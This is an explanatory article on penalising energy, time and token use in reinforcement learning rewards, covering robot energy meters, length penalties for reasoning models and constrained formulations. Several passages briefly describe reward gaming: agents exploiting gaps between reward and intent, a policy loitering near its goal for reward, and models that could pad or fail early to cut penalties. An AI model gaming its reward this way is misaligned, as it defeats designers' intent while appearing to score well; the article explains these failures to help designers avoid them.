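# Resource penalties in reinforcement learning: designing rewards for agents with energy, time or budget limits

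## Reinforcement learning, resource costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying them out and receiving a score. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, to control equipment such as data-centre cooling and, in recent years, to train large language models. A robot drains its battery as it acts, a language model uses computing time for every word it writes, and a program that calls paid online services spends money. If the score counts only success at the task, nothing in training discourages wasting these resources. A designer can subtract a penalty for resource use from the score, or set a limit and accept only behaviour that stays within it.

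### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a delivery round.

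Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that actions with better results than expected become more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) points out that this method, unlike supervised learning, does not use training data that contain the right answers.

The quantity that training maximises is the return, the total reward over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

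G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps after the first reward adds only about 5.9 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Bista gives the example of a drone hovering over a crowd of users as a flying radio mast, with its battery running low. Staying earns the most reward now, but the drone may lose power and fail its mission if it doesn't leave to recharge. A discount factor close to 1 gives that later failure more weight in the present decision.

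### A delivery robot with a 100 Wh battery

Consider a delivery robot that leaves its depot with a full battery of 100 watt-hours (Wh). It has four jobs on offer:

| Job | Worth (units of reward) | Energy used (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 30 |
| C | 8 | 40 |
| D | 3 | 30 |

All four jobs are worth 30 in total, but they need 120 Wh, which is 20 Wh more than the battery holds, so the robot must skip at least one. The state includes the battery's charge, the robot's position and the jobs still open. The robot can take a job, drive somewhere or go home, and it receives the reward when it completes a delivery. For now, the energy figures are exact and a half-finished job earns nothing.

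Even a reward for deliveries alone can teach this robot to save some energy. If the battery can go flat in the training simulation, the robot misses a delivery when it does, which lowers its return. But this discourages waste only when the battery is at risk of running out. On a day with energy to spare, a long route and a short one that deliver the same parcels earn the same reward (discounting aside), so training does not favor the short one.

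### Language models that reason in tokens

A language model can also be the agent. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new token added. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response.

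A program can score tasks with checkable answers. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) lists unit tests for code and exact-answer checks for mathematics among the usual signals. Models trained this way write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) connects this length to the scoring, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. The reward therefore does nothing to hold the length down. Responses presumably grow because longer reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so some of the extra tokens are useful. But the user of the finished model waits longer and pays more, and *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* notes that long responses also make training more expensive.

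Training set-ups normally cap the length of a response. *ReLaX* (2025), for instance, defines the training problem with a maximum response length. But tokens below the cap carry no penalty. For agents that work through a task over many turns, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) measures resource use in steps, tokens or API calls (requests to outside software).

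### The resource penalty

A resource penalty puts consumption into the reward itself. If r is the task reward for a step and c is the amount of the resource that the step used, the agent trains on

r′ = r − λc

The penalty weight λ (lambda) converts units of the resource into units of reward. Without discounting, the agent's score for an episode is its total task reward minus λ times its total consumption. At λ = 0.1 per Wh, job A contributes 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. For a language model, the resource is usually tokens, and researchers call the penalty a length penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and λ is 0.0002 per token, the 50-token answer scores 0.99 and the 2,000-token answer scores 0.60.

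The penalty weight λ is the most task reward worth giving up to save one Wh under r′. Designers can't look λ up, because it depends on the scale they chose for the task reward. Bista writes the drone's reward as a weighted sum, with a positive term for service quality and negative terms for energy, collisions and broken constraints. In Bista's account, too much weight on service makes drones waste energy, while too much on energy makes them save their batteries but serve users poorly. A sensible λ depends on the resource's shadow price, the extra task reward that one more unit would make possible.

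Resource penalties matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because a penalty only approximates what the designer values, and the agent optimises the reward as written. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) give a small example in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated underwater vehicles with a bonus that grew as the thruster commands got smaller, a common shortcut for saving energy. When one vehicle had to hold its position, the policy trained with the bonus used an average of 2,029 watts and succeeded 18% of the time, while a policy trained with no energy term used 1,908 watts and succeeded 71% of the time. The difference in power is well within the spread between test episodes, so the result does not prove that the bonus wasted energy, but the bonus sharply reduced the success rate without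 saving power. One plausible reason is that smaller commands do not always mean lower power. A thruster's consumption rises faster than its thrust and is higher in reverse, and the bonus accounted for neither. Agents can also exploit gaps between the reward and the designer's intent to score well without doing the task as intended, a failure known as gaming.

### The constrained Markov decision process

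Instead of charging for a resource, the designer can leave the task reward alone and state a limit separately. The standard mathematical form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the loop of states, actions and rewards, with the condition that what happens next depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. If R(π) is the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average over all the chance events involved, and C(π) is its expected total cost, then the problem is:

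maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the version that much of machine learning uses. It allows several costs, each with its own limit, and cites a 1999 work by Eitan Altman for the theory. A policy that exceeds a limit is ruled out, whatever its task reward, and the remaining policies are compared on task reward alone. With a budget of 100 Wh, a policy that uses 99 Wh therefore beats one that uses 40 Wh if its task reward is even slightly higher, whereas a penalty would count the additional 59 Wh against it.

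The definition usually discounts costs in the same way as rewards. This is convenient for the algorithms but poorly suited to a battery, since a watt-hour used in the evening drains it as much as one used in the morning. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses discounted costs in its learning algorithms but undiscounted totals in its evaluation.

One practical advantage of the constraint is that people understand the units of the budget. Wang and colleagues set theirs in watts, and argue that no one can tell in advance what power level a given penalty weight will produce. Constraints and penalties are still closely related, because many algorithms meet the budget with a multiplier, which is a penalty weight that rises automatically while consumption is over budget and falls while it is under.

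*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, explains why budgets cause trouble for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Constraints would fit the hypothesis if they were only an indirect way of finding the right λ. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

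A penalty weight cannot always single out the best policy within a budget. Suppose a machine has one optional action, which earns a reward of 1 and uses 50 Wh, and its budget is 25 Wh on average. The best policy takes the action half the time, at random. If the penalty weight λ is below 0.02 per Wh, the merged reward is highest when the machine always acts, and if λ is above 0.02, it is highest when the machine never acts. At exactly 0.02 the reward and the penalty cancel, so every policy scores zero, including the one that always acts and uses twice the budget. The post argues that, in general, the solution to the constrained problem does maximise the merged reward at the right weight, but other policies may maximise it equally well, and some of those can break the budget. It also concedes that randomised policies are hard to get accepted, because random decisions raise questions of accountability.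 A designer who rules them out gives up part of the benefit of using a constraint.

### A preference, an average limit and a hard limit

A designer who asks for an agent that "uses less energy" may mean different things. The mildest is a preference for using less when little is lost by doing so. For example, if two routes deliver the same parcels, a robot's owner would like it to take the shorter one, because electricity costs money. The robot may still use any amount of energy if the job is worth it. A penalty expresses this preference directly.

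An average limit requires expected consumption to stay within a stated amount. It suits a resource that many runs share, such as a monthly electricity allowance or the computing budget for answering a million questions. One run can exceed the average if others use little enough to offset it. The CMDP, as defined with expected cost, imposes an average limit.

A hard limit bounds consumption on every run, which is usually what people mean when they say the robot must never run out. Suppose the robot's plans need 60 Wh on half of its days and 130 Wh on the other half. The average of 95 Wh is within 100 Wh, but the robot runs out of energy in the street on half of its days. McMahan and Zhu (2023) make the same point about fuel tanks in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they write that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas".

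*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a constraint. One requires the expected total cost to stay within a threshold, and another requires the total cost to stay within it with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu require the running total to stay within the budget at every moment. For a robot that cannot recharge on the way, this adds nothing to the probability-1 constraint, because the running total only grows. It matters a great deal if the robot can recharge, because a plan can meet the budget by the end of the day and still leave the battery empty at noon.

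Terminology is less standardized than the mathematics. *TARC* (2025), which concerns how often a robot's controller should be consulted, uses "hard constraint" for a budget on the expected number of consultations. This limits only the average, so individual runs can exceed it, and it is worth checking a paper's formula before relying on its terminology.

Tetteh and Fleming show that a policy can meet a budget on average while far exceeding it in some episodes. In their example, a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 satisfies a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Their experiments, where the cost counts safety violations rather than energy, had similar results. On one simulated navigation task, only one of five standard algorithms met the budget of 25. Its mean cost was 19, but its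 worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. These figures come from only three training runs, but no policy in the comparison kept its worst tenth within the budget on this task or on two others.

McMahan and Zhu show that setting a lower average budget is not a dependable way to enforce a hard limit. In the worst case, a policy that is optimal under an average limit can exceed a hard limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and a budget small enough to prevent this can sacrifice almost all of the reward. Hard limits also make computation more difficult because they include the knapsack problem, which is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every large knapsack problem efficiently. The delivery robot's choice of jobs is a knapsack problem with only sixteen combinations, few enough to check by hand. For larger problems, McMahan and Zhu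 give exact methods that run efficiently when resource use is measured in sufficiently coarse units.

A battery physically limits the robot to 100 Wh, whatever its policy. But the owner wants the robot to be back at the depot before the battery is empty, so the constraint has to apply to the energy that the whole plan requires, including the drive home. Similarly, a maximum response length guarantees that a language model stops, but a model that reaches the cap halfway through its reasoning has used its entire allowance without giving an answer.

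## Measuring a resource and putting its cost in the reward

A resource penalty needs a way to measure how much of the resource the agent uses and a rule that turns this amount into a deduction from the reward. The rule r′ = r − λc, where r is the original reward and c is the amount used, subtracts the same amount, λ, for every unit. Other rules penalize use only once it reaches a threshold, penalize only successful runs, or penalize use more on easy problems than on hard ones. The choice of measurement matters as much as the rule, because the agent learns to save only what is measured.

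### Measuring a robot's energy

Engineers usually train walking robots in simulation, where there is no real battery to measure. Most estimates of energy use are instead calculated from the torque τ (turning force) at each joint and the speed q̇ at which the joint turns, both of which the simulator provides.

| Meter | What it adds up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | τ² over all joints | Speed, and therefore mechanical work |
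| Absolute mechanical power | Torque × speed over all joints, ignoring the sign | Heat in the motors, including motors that hold a load still |
| Calibrated electrical model | Mechanical power plus heat in the motors, in watts | Computers, sensors and any loss not in the model |
| Measured battery draw | Voltage × current at the supply | Which joint or movement used the power |

Squared torque is the crudest of these and still common. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, reuse existing reward functions for several legged robots. For the ANYmal quadrupeds, the reward subtracts 0.00001 times the squared torque, and for three Unitree quadrupeds it subtracts 0.0002 times the squared torque. The formula does have a physical basis. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the current heats the motor's windings (its coils of wire) in proportion to the square of the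 current. *SurGE* (2026), which concerns the design of hopping robots, writes this heat as

P_heat = τ²R/K_t²

where R is the resistance of the motor and K_t is its torque per ampere. Squared torque is therefore the heat in the windings without the conversion factor R/K_t². This factor differs between motors, so a sum of squared torques cannot be read as watts. It also ignores work: a leg that pushes with the same torque at twice the speed does twice the work for the same charge.

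Mechanical power includes this work but not the heat. A motor holding a load in place draws current, but its mechanical power is zero because its speed is zero. Suppose the delivery robot waits on a slope and uses its motors, not a brake, to keep from rolling back. If they draw 10 amperes through a resistance of 0.2 ohms, they turn 20 watts into heat. A ten-minute wait then uses 3.3 Wh, none of which is included in mechanical power. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) warns that mechanical power can underestimate battery current in phases of high torque and little motion. Its main energy measure is the sum of absolute torques.

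Braking further complicates measuring mechanical power, because torque times speed is negative when a joint moves against its motor. Suppose one joint delivers 50 W while another absorbs 30 W. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses absolute mechanical power, which would be 80 W here, as if braking used as much energy as pushing. A signed sum gives 20 W, as if the robot recovered all the braking energy. Counting only the joint that delivers power gives 50 W, which suits a robot whose electronics can't recover any braking energy.

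A calibrated electrical model combines mechanical work and heat, using constants for the robot's own motors. *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots* (2025) adds the heat in the windings to the total mechanical power, which it sets to zero when negative because it assumes that braking cannot recharge the battery. Arm, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments*, put a similar model into the reward of a 15.65 kg quadruped. Their baseline policy instead had the usual penalties on squared torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes of action. They ran both policies on the real robot and measured the voltage and current at its power supply. At 0.4 metres per second, the policy trained on the electrical model used 23.4 W for walking, 23% less than the baseline. This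 confirms that a policy trained on modelled power can save measured power, but it does not isolate the effect of replacing squared torque, because the two rewards also differed in other ways.

The 23.4 W excludes the 77 W that the robot draws when all its systems are on but its joints apply no torque. With this standby power included, the total falls from about 107 W to about 100 W, a saving of 6.5%. Leaving out standby power makes sense when comparing ways of walking, but the battery has to supply that power too.

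Two ways of measuring a resource can also rank policies differently. In *PhySA* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained with a new method used a mean mechanical power of 569 W, compared with 1,000 W under another method, but the average size of its torques was 6% higher. Its joints moved more slowly and pushed slightly harder. The new policy would therefore receive a smaller penalty on mechanical power but probably a larger one on squared torque.

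Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, observe that legged robots often stop because a few joint motors overheat long before the battery is empty. They train a quadruped with a reward for lowering the temperatures at which its hottest motors would eventually settle, which they predict from squared torques and joint speeds. Saving energy in a cool motor does not extend the walk if another motor is about to overheat.

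### Energy per completed task and mean power

Power is energy per unit of time, so a policy can lower its mean power just by working slowly. Suppose one policy draws 50 W and takes an hour to make a delivery, while another draws 80 W and takes half an hour. The slow policy has the lower mean power but uses 50 Wh per delivery, against 40 Wh for the fast one. For a robot with a fixed battery, energy per delivery is what matters. Mean power matters more if the supply limits power, as a solar panel does.

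Standby power gives higher speed a further advantage. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot that Arm and colleagues tested uses about 251 joules per metre, of which only 58.5 are for walking and the rest are for standby. If it could walk twice as fast for twice the walking power, its walking energy per metre would stay the same and its standby energy per metre would halve. The total would fall to about 155 joules per metre, although mean power would rise.

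To compare robots of different weights and speeds, researchers use the cost of transport, which *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as

CoT = E/(mgd) = P/(mgv)

where E is the energy used over a distance d, P is the mean power, v is the speed and mg is the robot's weight. Because the formula divides power by speed, a robot can't improve its score merely by drawing less power and covering less ground. For the quadruped above, the cost of transport is about 0.38 without standby power and 1.6 with it.

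Energy per completed task should include the energy spent on failed attempts. The two underwater-vehicle policies that Wang and colleagues compared drew nearly the same power, but one succeeded about four times as often. If their episodes lasted equally long, it used about a quarter as much energy per success.

### An energy penalty that produced gaits

In 2021, a signed version of mechanical power was enough to influence how a robot walked. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, drew on research that explains changes of gait in horses by the energy that each gait costs at each speed. They trained policies for a 12 kg quadruped, the Unitree A1, without giving them any example gaits. The reward contained a bonus for staying up, penalties for departing from the target speed and direction, and the energy term

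−0.04 × (τ₁q̇₁ + … + τ₁₂q̇₁₂)

which covers the robot's twelve motors. This meter credits braking in full and omits the heat in the windings. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the robot's actual consumption directly.

They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving its feet one after another. At 0.9 it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs moving together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all its feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The same gaits appeared on the real robot. In simulation, the three policies used 65%, 47% and 3% less energy per metre than a conventional controller that did not directly optimise for energy.

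Without the energy term, the policies tapped their feet rapidly, which wasted energy and did not transfer to the real robot. But the energy term was not enough by itself. When Fu and colleagues trained on flat ground, all ten runs produced unstable gaits, so they used slightly uneven ground instead. Their first attempt to train one policy for the whole range of speeds also failed, because the policy learned to walk and trot but not to bounce.

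### Measuring what a software agent uses

Resource use is easier to count for a software agent, but there are more resources to choose from. Suppose an agent can answer a question by reasoning at length or by querying a paid database. Tokens cost $10 per million and take a hundredth of a second each to generate, while each query costs 5 cents and takes 20 seconds.

| | Reasoning at length | Querying the database |
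|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 300 |
| Tool calls | 0 | 2 |
| Money | $0.03 | $0.103 |
| Elapsed time | 30 s | 43 s |

A penalty on tokens favours the database, whereas a penalty on tool calls, money or elapsed time favours reasoning. A token count is exact and repeatable, but it leaves out time spent waiting for other software, and a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model. A count of tool calls gives a word lookup the same weight as an hour-long simulation. Money puts everything on one scale, but prices may change after training. Elapsed time is what the user notices, but it varies with hardware and server load, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards on different days, which makes learning harder.

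Reducing the use of one resource may not reduce another by as much. In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using single tokens that stand for visual operations, such as drawing a line. On one set of picture puzzles, ATLAS used 4.9 times fewer tokens than a model that writes code for these operations. It also took about 5 times less time per question, but its peak memory was only 1.8 times lower, so token count was a much better guide to time than to memory.

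### Four ways to charge for tokens

After choosing how to measure token use, the designer decides which tokens to penalize and in which answers. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let n be the number of tokens. The table shows scores for three answers, with a penalty λ of 0.0005 per token and a threshold L of 600 tokens.

| Form | Reward | Correct, 400 tokens | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens |
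|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y − λn | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Success-gated | y(1 − λn) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Above a threshold | y − λ max(0, n − L) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Hard cutoff | y if n ≤ L, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear penalty is the natural choice when every token uses the same amount of the resource. The agent also learns from it when a problem is not worth attempting. If a serious attempt takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds with probability p, its average score is p − 0.5, while an immediate wrong guess scores about zero. The attempt therefore raises the average score only if it succeeds more than half the time. This is reasonable if 1,000 tokens are worth half a correct answer, but it can be harmful early in training, because a model that still fails at most problems can raise its score most easily by failing in fewer tokens.

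A success gate removes this incentive by applying the token penalty only to correct answers. All wrong answers then score zero, so the model gains nothing by giving up early, but it also gains nothing by stopping when a problem is hopeless. A gate would be a poor fit for the delivery robot's energy use, since failed deliveries drain the battery too. The gated formula in the table also needs a limit on the penalty, because at λ = 0.0005 a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores −0.5, which is worse than a wrong answer.

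A length penalty with a threshold lowers the reward only for unusually long answers, so those of ordinary length are unaffected. In ATLAS, Guo and colleagues use a penalty that grows linearly above a set length until it reaches a maximum. When they trained the model again without the penalty, responses became 43.8% longer on average, and accuracy on BLINK, a set of visual tasks, fell from 51.3% to 49.2%. The extra tokens therefore brought no gain in accuracy. The 2.1-point fall is weaker evidence that the penalty improved accuracy, because Guo and colleagues report only one score for each version.

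The same set of experiments shows that a success gate does not prevent a model from padding correct answers with rewarded tokens. Guo and colleagues gave a bonus for using the special visual tokens, but only when the final answer was correct, and they penalised excessive use. When they removed the penalty, the bonus led the model to write up to 18.7 of these tokens per response, and accuracy fell to 47.0%.

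Designers of robot rewards sometimes turn the charge into a bonus for low consumption. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* rewards each group of joints with

w × exp(−P/μ)

where P is the group's absolute mechanical power, w is the size of the bonus and μ is half the group's nominal peak power. The bonus is w at zero power, 0.37w at half the peak and 0.14w at the peak. It can't grow without limit and overwhelm the task reward, as a linear penalty can. On the other hand, saving a watt earns less when consumption is high, and a robot that stands still and uses no power collects the full bonus.

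### ThinkPrune and the hard cutoff

The hard cutoff needs no penalty weight. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to shorten the reasoning of models that already solve mathematics problems at length. During training, it discards every token beyond a limit L and gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct answer. It also includes the limit in the prompt.

Using fewer tokens below the limit doesn't raise the reward, and a correct answer that exceeds the limit by one token scores the same as a wrong one. If the limit is far below the model's usual response length, almost every attempt scores zero, which provides little signal for training. Hou and colleagues therefore tighten the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems with a higher limit of 32,768 tokens.

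| Model | Accuracy before → after | Mean tokens before → after | Trained directly at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens |

Tightening the token limit in rounds worked better than training directly at 2,000 tokens for the two smaller models. For QwQ-32B, the largest, it saved a few more tokens but did not preserve accuracy any better. Only one model became more accurate, and it was the only one not already trained with reinforcement learning. Its small gain may come from the additional training itself, which could have hidden a loss caused by the limit. Hou and colleagues also deliberately allowed some loss when choosing which saved version of a model to keep. They took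 the one with the shortest answers among those that lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on a validation set.

Even after the last round, the average response was well over 2,000 tokens. The cutoff had taught the models to write less, but it did not limit them after training. They still wrote longer answers to harder problems. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, the smallest reduction in length was 44%, and the DeepSeek model's responses averaged 5,631 tokens.

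### Charges relative to other attempts

A fixed price or limit treats 1,000 tokens on an easy sum and 1,000 tokens on a competition problem alike. One way round this is to compare each answer with other answers to the same problem. Many language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average, so the lengths needed for this comparison are already available. A simple relative charge is

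λ(n − n_min)/(n_max − n_min)

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers in the group. For the three answers scored above, the 100-token answer pays nothing, the 400-token answer pays a third of λ and the 1,000-token answer pays all of λ. Here λ is the largest possible charge and not a price per token. The designer doesn't need to know how long a good answer should be. But the longest answer always pays in full, even if it has 110 tokens and the shortest has 100.

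Standard GRPO also makes penalties relative, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of the linear penalty. Doubling λ then doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so λ cancels out. As a result, even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect on problems that the model always solves.

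### The adaptive length penalty

Another approach is to make tokens cheaper on problems that the model finds hard. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, propose the adaptive length penalty, which uses the share of attempts that succeed as a measure of how easy the problem is. In the notation used here, the reward is

R = y − λn × max(p, 1/K)

where K is the number of attempts at the problem and p is the fraction that are correct. With λ = 0.0005 and 16 attempts, 1,000 tokens cost 0.47 on a problem that the model solves 15 times and 0.03 on one that it solves once. The term 1/K keeps a small charge on problems that it never solves.

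The argument for this scaling is that an easy problem needs little reasoning, so extra tokens are likely to be wasted, while a hard problem may need them. But a low solve rate doesn't show that more tokens would help. If a problem is beyond the model's ability, the scaling nearly removes the penalty for tokens that don't help.

Xiang and colleagues trained a small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, with this penalty. On the MATH-500 problems, its average answer length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On the harder AIME problems, the length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, while accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. Across all the test problems, the trained model spent 21% of its tokens on the easiest half. The ratio of tokens spent on hard problems to tokens spent on easy ones rose from 2.4 to 5.4, so the model shortened its answers to easy problems by a larger proportion.

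The accuracy results are less clear, because Xiang and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so most of its answers must have reached the limit or come close. When Hou and colleagues tested the same original model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, it scored 40% on the 2024 AIME problems. The comparison at 4,096 tokens shows that the penalty helps a model work within a tight limit, but not whether it lowers the accuracy the model would have with more room.

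Xiang and colleagues used a weight of only 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 tokens reduced the reward by at most 0.0002. Such a small penalty probably works because GRPO magnifies it in groups where every answer is correct. The same rescaling would also magnify the penalty in groups where every answer is wrong, which would weaken the intended protection for hard problems.

*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) later adapted the penalty to a model that answers questions about images and videos in one of three modes, from a direct answer to extended deliberation, multiplying the penalty by a factor that depends on the mode. Its models averaged 95 tokens, compared with 417 for models that always reason at length, but the reward has seven components, so the reduction cannot be attributed to this penalty alone. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes other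 variants, including penalties whose weight adjusts automatically as accuracy changes.

### Charging only for tokens after the first correct answer

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then go on checking it. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, charge only for this last part. If the final answer is correct, the penalty is

λ(n − n_first)/n

where n_first is the number of tokens up to the first appearance of the correct answer. If the final answer is wrong, the penalty is zero, so this form includes a success gate. They set λ to 1. A 1,000-token response that first reaches the right answer after 400 tokens therefore loses 0.6.

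This penalty needs no length limit and leaves the model free to find and correct mistakes. But it requires a known answer to search for, so it can't be used for open-ended tasks. Because the penalty is measured as a share of the whole response, a model can also lower it by writing more before the first correct answer.

Before training with the penalty, Rakotonirina and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the model imitate selected examples of its own reasoning. In the version that also removed the summary before the final answer, responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B became 28% shorter on average over seven sets of tasks, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Responses from the larger Qwen3-32B became 40% shorter, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. The trained model was also less likely to check an answer by a second method. During training, checking an answer that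 is already correct only increases the penalty, but the model has to choose whether to check without confirmation that its answer is correct.

The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several other penalties. They compared the results using a score that counts correct answers only if they are shorter than a threshold, averaged over thresholds up to the original model's mean answer length.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Score |
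|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6 |
| Charge relative to the shortest and longest answers in the group | 70.5 |
| Charge rising from 8,000 to 10,000 tokens | 71.6 |
| Hard cutoff at 8,000 tokens | 72.7 |
| Higher reward for the shorter of two correct answers | 74.0 |
| Charge after the first correct answer, without fine-tuning | 73.2 |
| Charge after the first correct answer, with fine-tuning | 76.6 |

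Much of the best result comes from fine-tuning, which scored 74.7 without reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, the penalty after the first correct answer scored slightly less than the reward for the shorter of two correct answers. The comparison also reports only one setting for most forms, and a different threshold or weight could change the ranking. The penalty relative to the shortest and longest answers raised the score on MATH-500 from 81.7 to 91.9, the best in the comparison, but lowered it on the 2025 AIME problems from 75.8 to 61.0. Although this penalty compares answers to the same problem, it evidently still cut reasoning that hard problems need.

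### Charging for time

Time can be charged like any other resource, by subtracting a fixed amount κ (kappa) for every step. The discount factor γ also makes delay costly, but in a different way. If the rewards still to come are worth V, waiting one step reduces their value to γV, so the delay costs

(1 − γ)V

Discounting penalizes a wasted step in proportion to the reward still to come. With γ = 0.99, a wasted step reduces the delivery robot's return by 0.2 when the remaining jobs are worth 20, and by 0.03 when they are worth 3. A flat penalty of 0.05 per step is the same however much reward remains.

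This changes which jobs are worth doing. Suppose job D, worth 3, takes 80 steps. With the flat charge it scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot does better to go home, provided that going home ends the charge. Discounting reduces the job's value to about 1.3 but can never make a positive reward negative, so the robot would still take the job if it had nothing better to do. After the last delivery, discounting gives the robot no reason to hurry back to the depot because no reward remains to be delayed, whereas a flat charge continues until it arrives. Discounting even favours delay when the agent expects a penalty, since a loss of 10 put off for ten steps counts as only 9.04.

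A fixed penalty per step suits a cost that accumulates with time regardless of the task, such as an operator's wages or the robot's standby power. Discounting suits rewards that lose a constant fraction of their value with each step of delay, or tasks with a constant risk at each step that the run will end. Designers often choose the discount factor γ to make training work rather than to reflect the value of time. Sabatini and colleagues use 0.97 with one learning algorithm and 0.99 with another, on robots that act every 0.02 seconds. A reward one second away keeps 22% of its value with 0.97 and 61% with 0.99, although a second is presumably worth the same to the robot's owner in both cases.

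Other parts of the reward can cancel a time penalty. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) uses a calibrated power model to train a robot with wheels and propellers, and also gives a small reward for every step that the robot stays upright. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops this reward, so a policy can collect more reward by staying near the goal than by reaching it. To prevent this, the reward for reaching the goal is larger when the robot arrives earlier in the episode.

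## Choosing the size of the penalty

If a budget limits what the agent can do, the right penalty weight λ is the resource's shadow price, which is the extra task reward the agent could gain from one more unit. Designers can calculate it for a small problem such as the delivery robot's day. For most other problems, they train the agent at several weights and compare the results.

### The shadow price of energy

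Suppose a customer offers the delivery robot a job that is worth v and uses e Wh. On a day when the battery can't cover every job, those e Wh are no longer available for other work, where they would have earned about λe at a shadow price of λ. The robot should therefore take the job only if

v > λe

An agent trained on r − λc makes the same choice, because doing the job changes its return by v − λe. The four jobs yield 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 units per Wh, so as λ rises the robot drops them one at a time, starting with D.

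| Penalty weight λ (per Wh) | Jobs taken | Energy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 120 Wh | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | A, B, C | 90 Wh | 27 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | A, B | 50 Wh | 19 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | A | 20 Wh | 10 |
| Above 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |

With any weight between 0.1 and 0.2, the robot chooses jobs A, B and C, the best plan that a 100 Wh battery allows. With a lower weight, it plans to use 120 Wh, more than the battery holds. At 0.25, it skips job C and returns with half its charge unused, earning 19 instead of 27.

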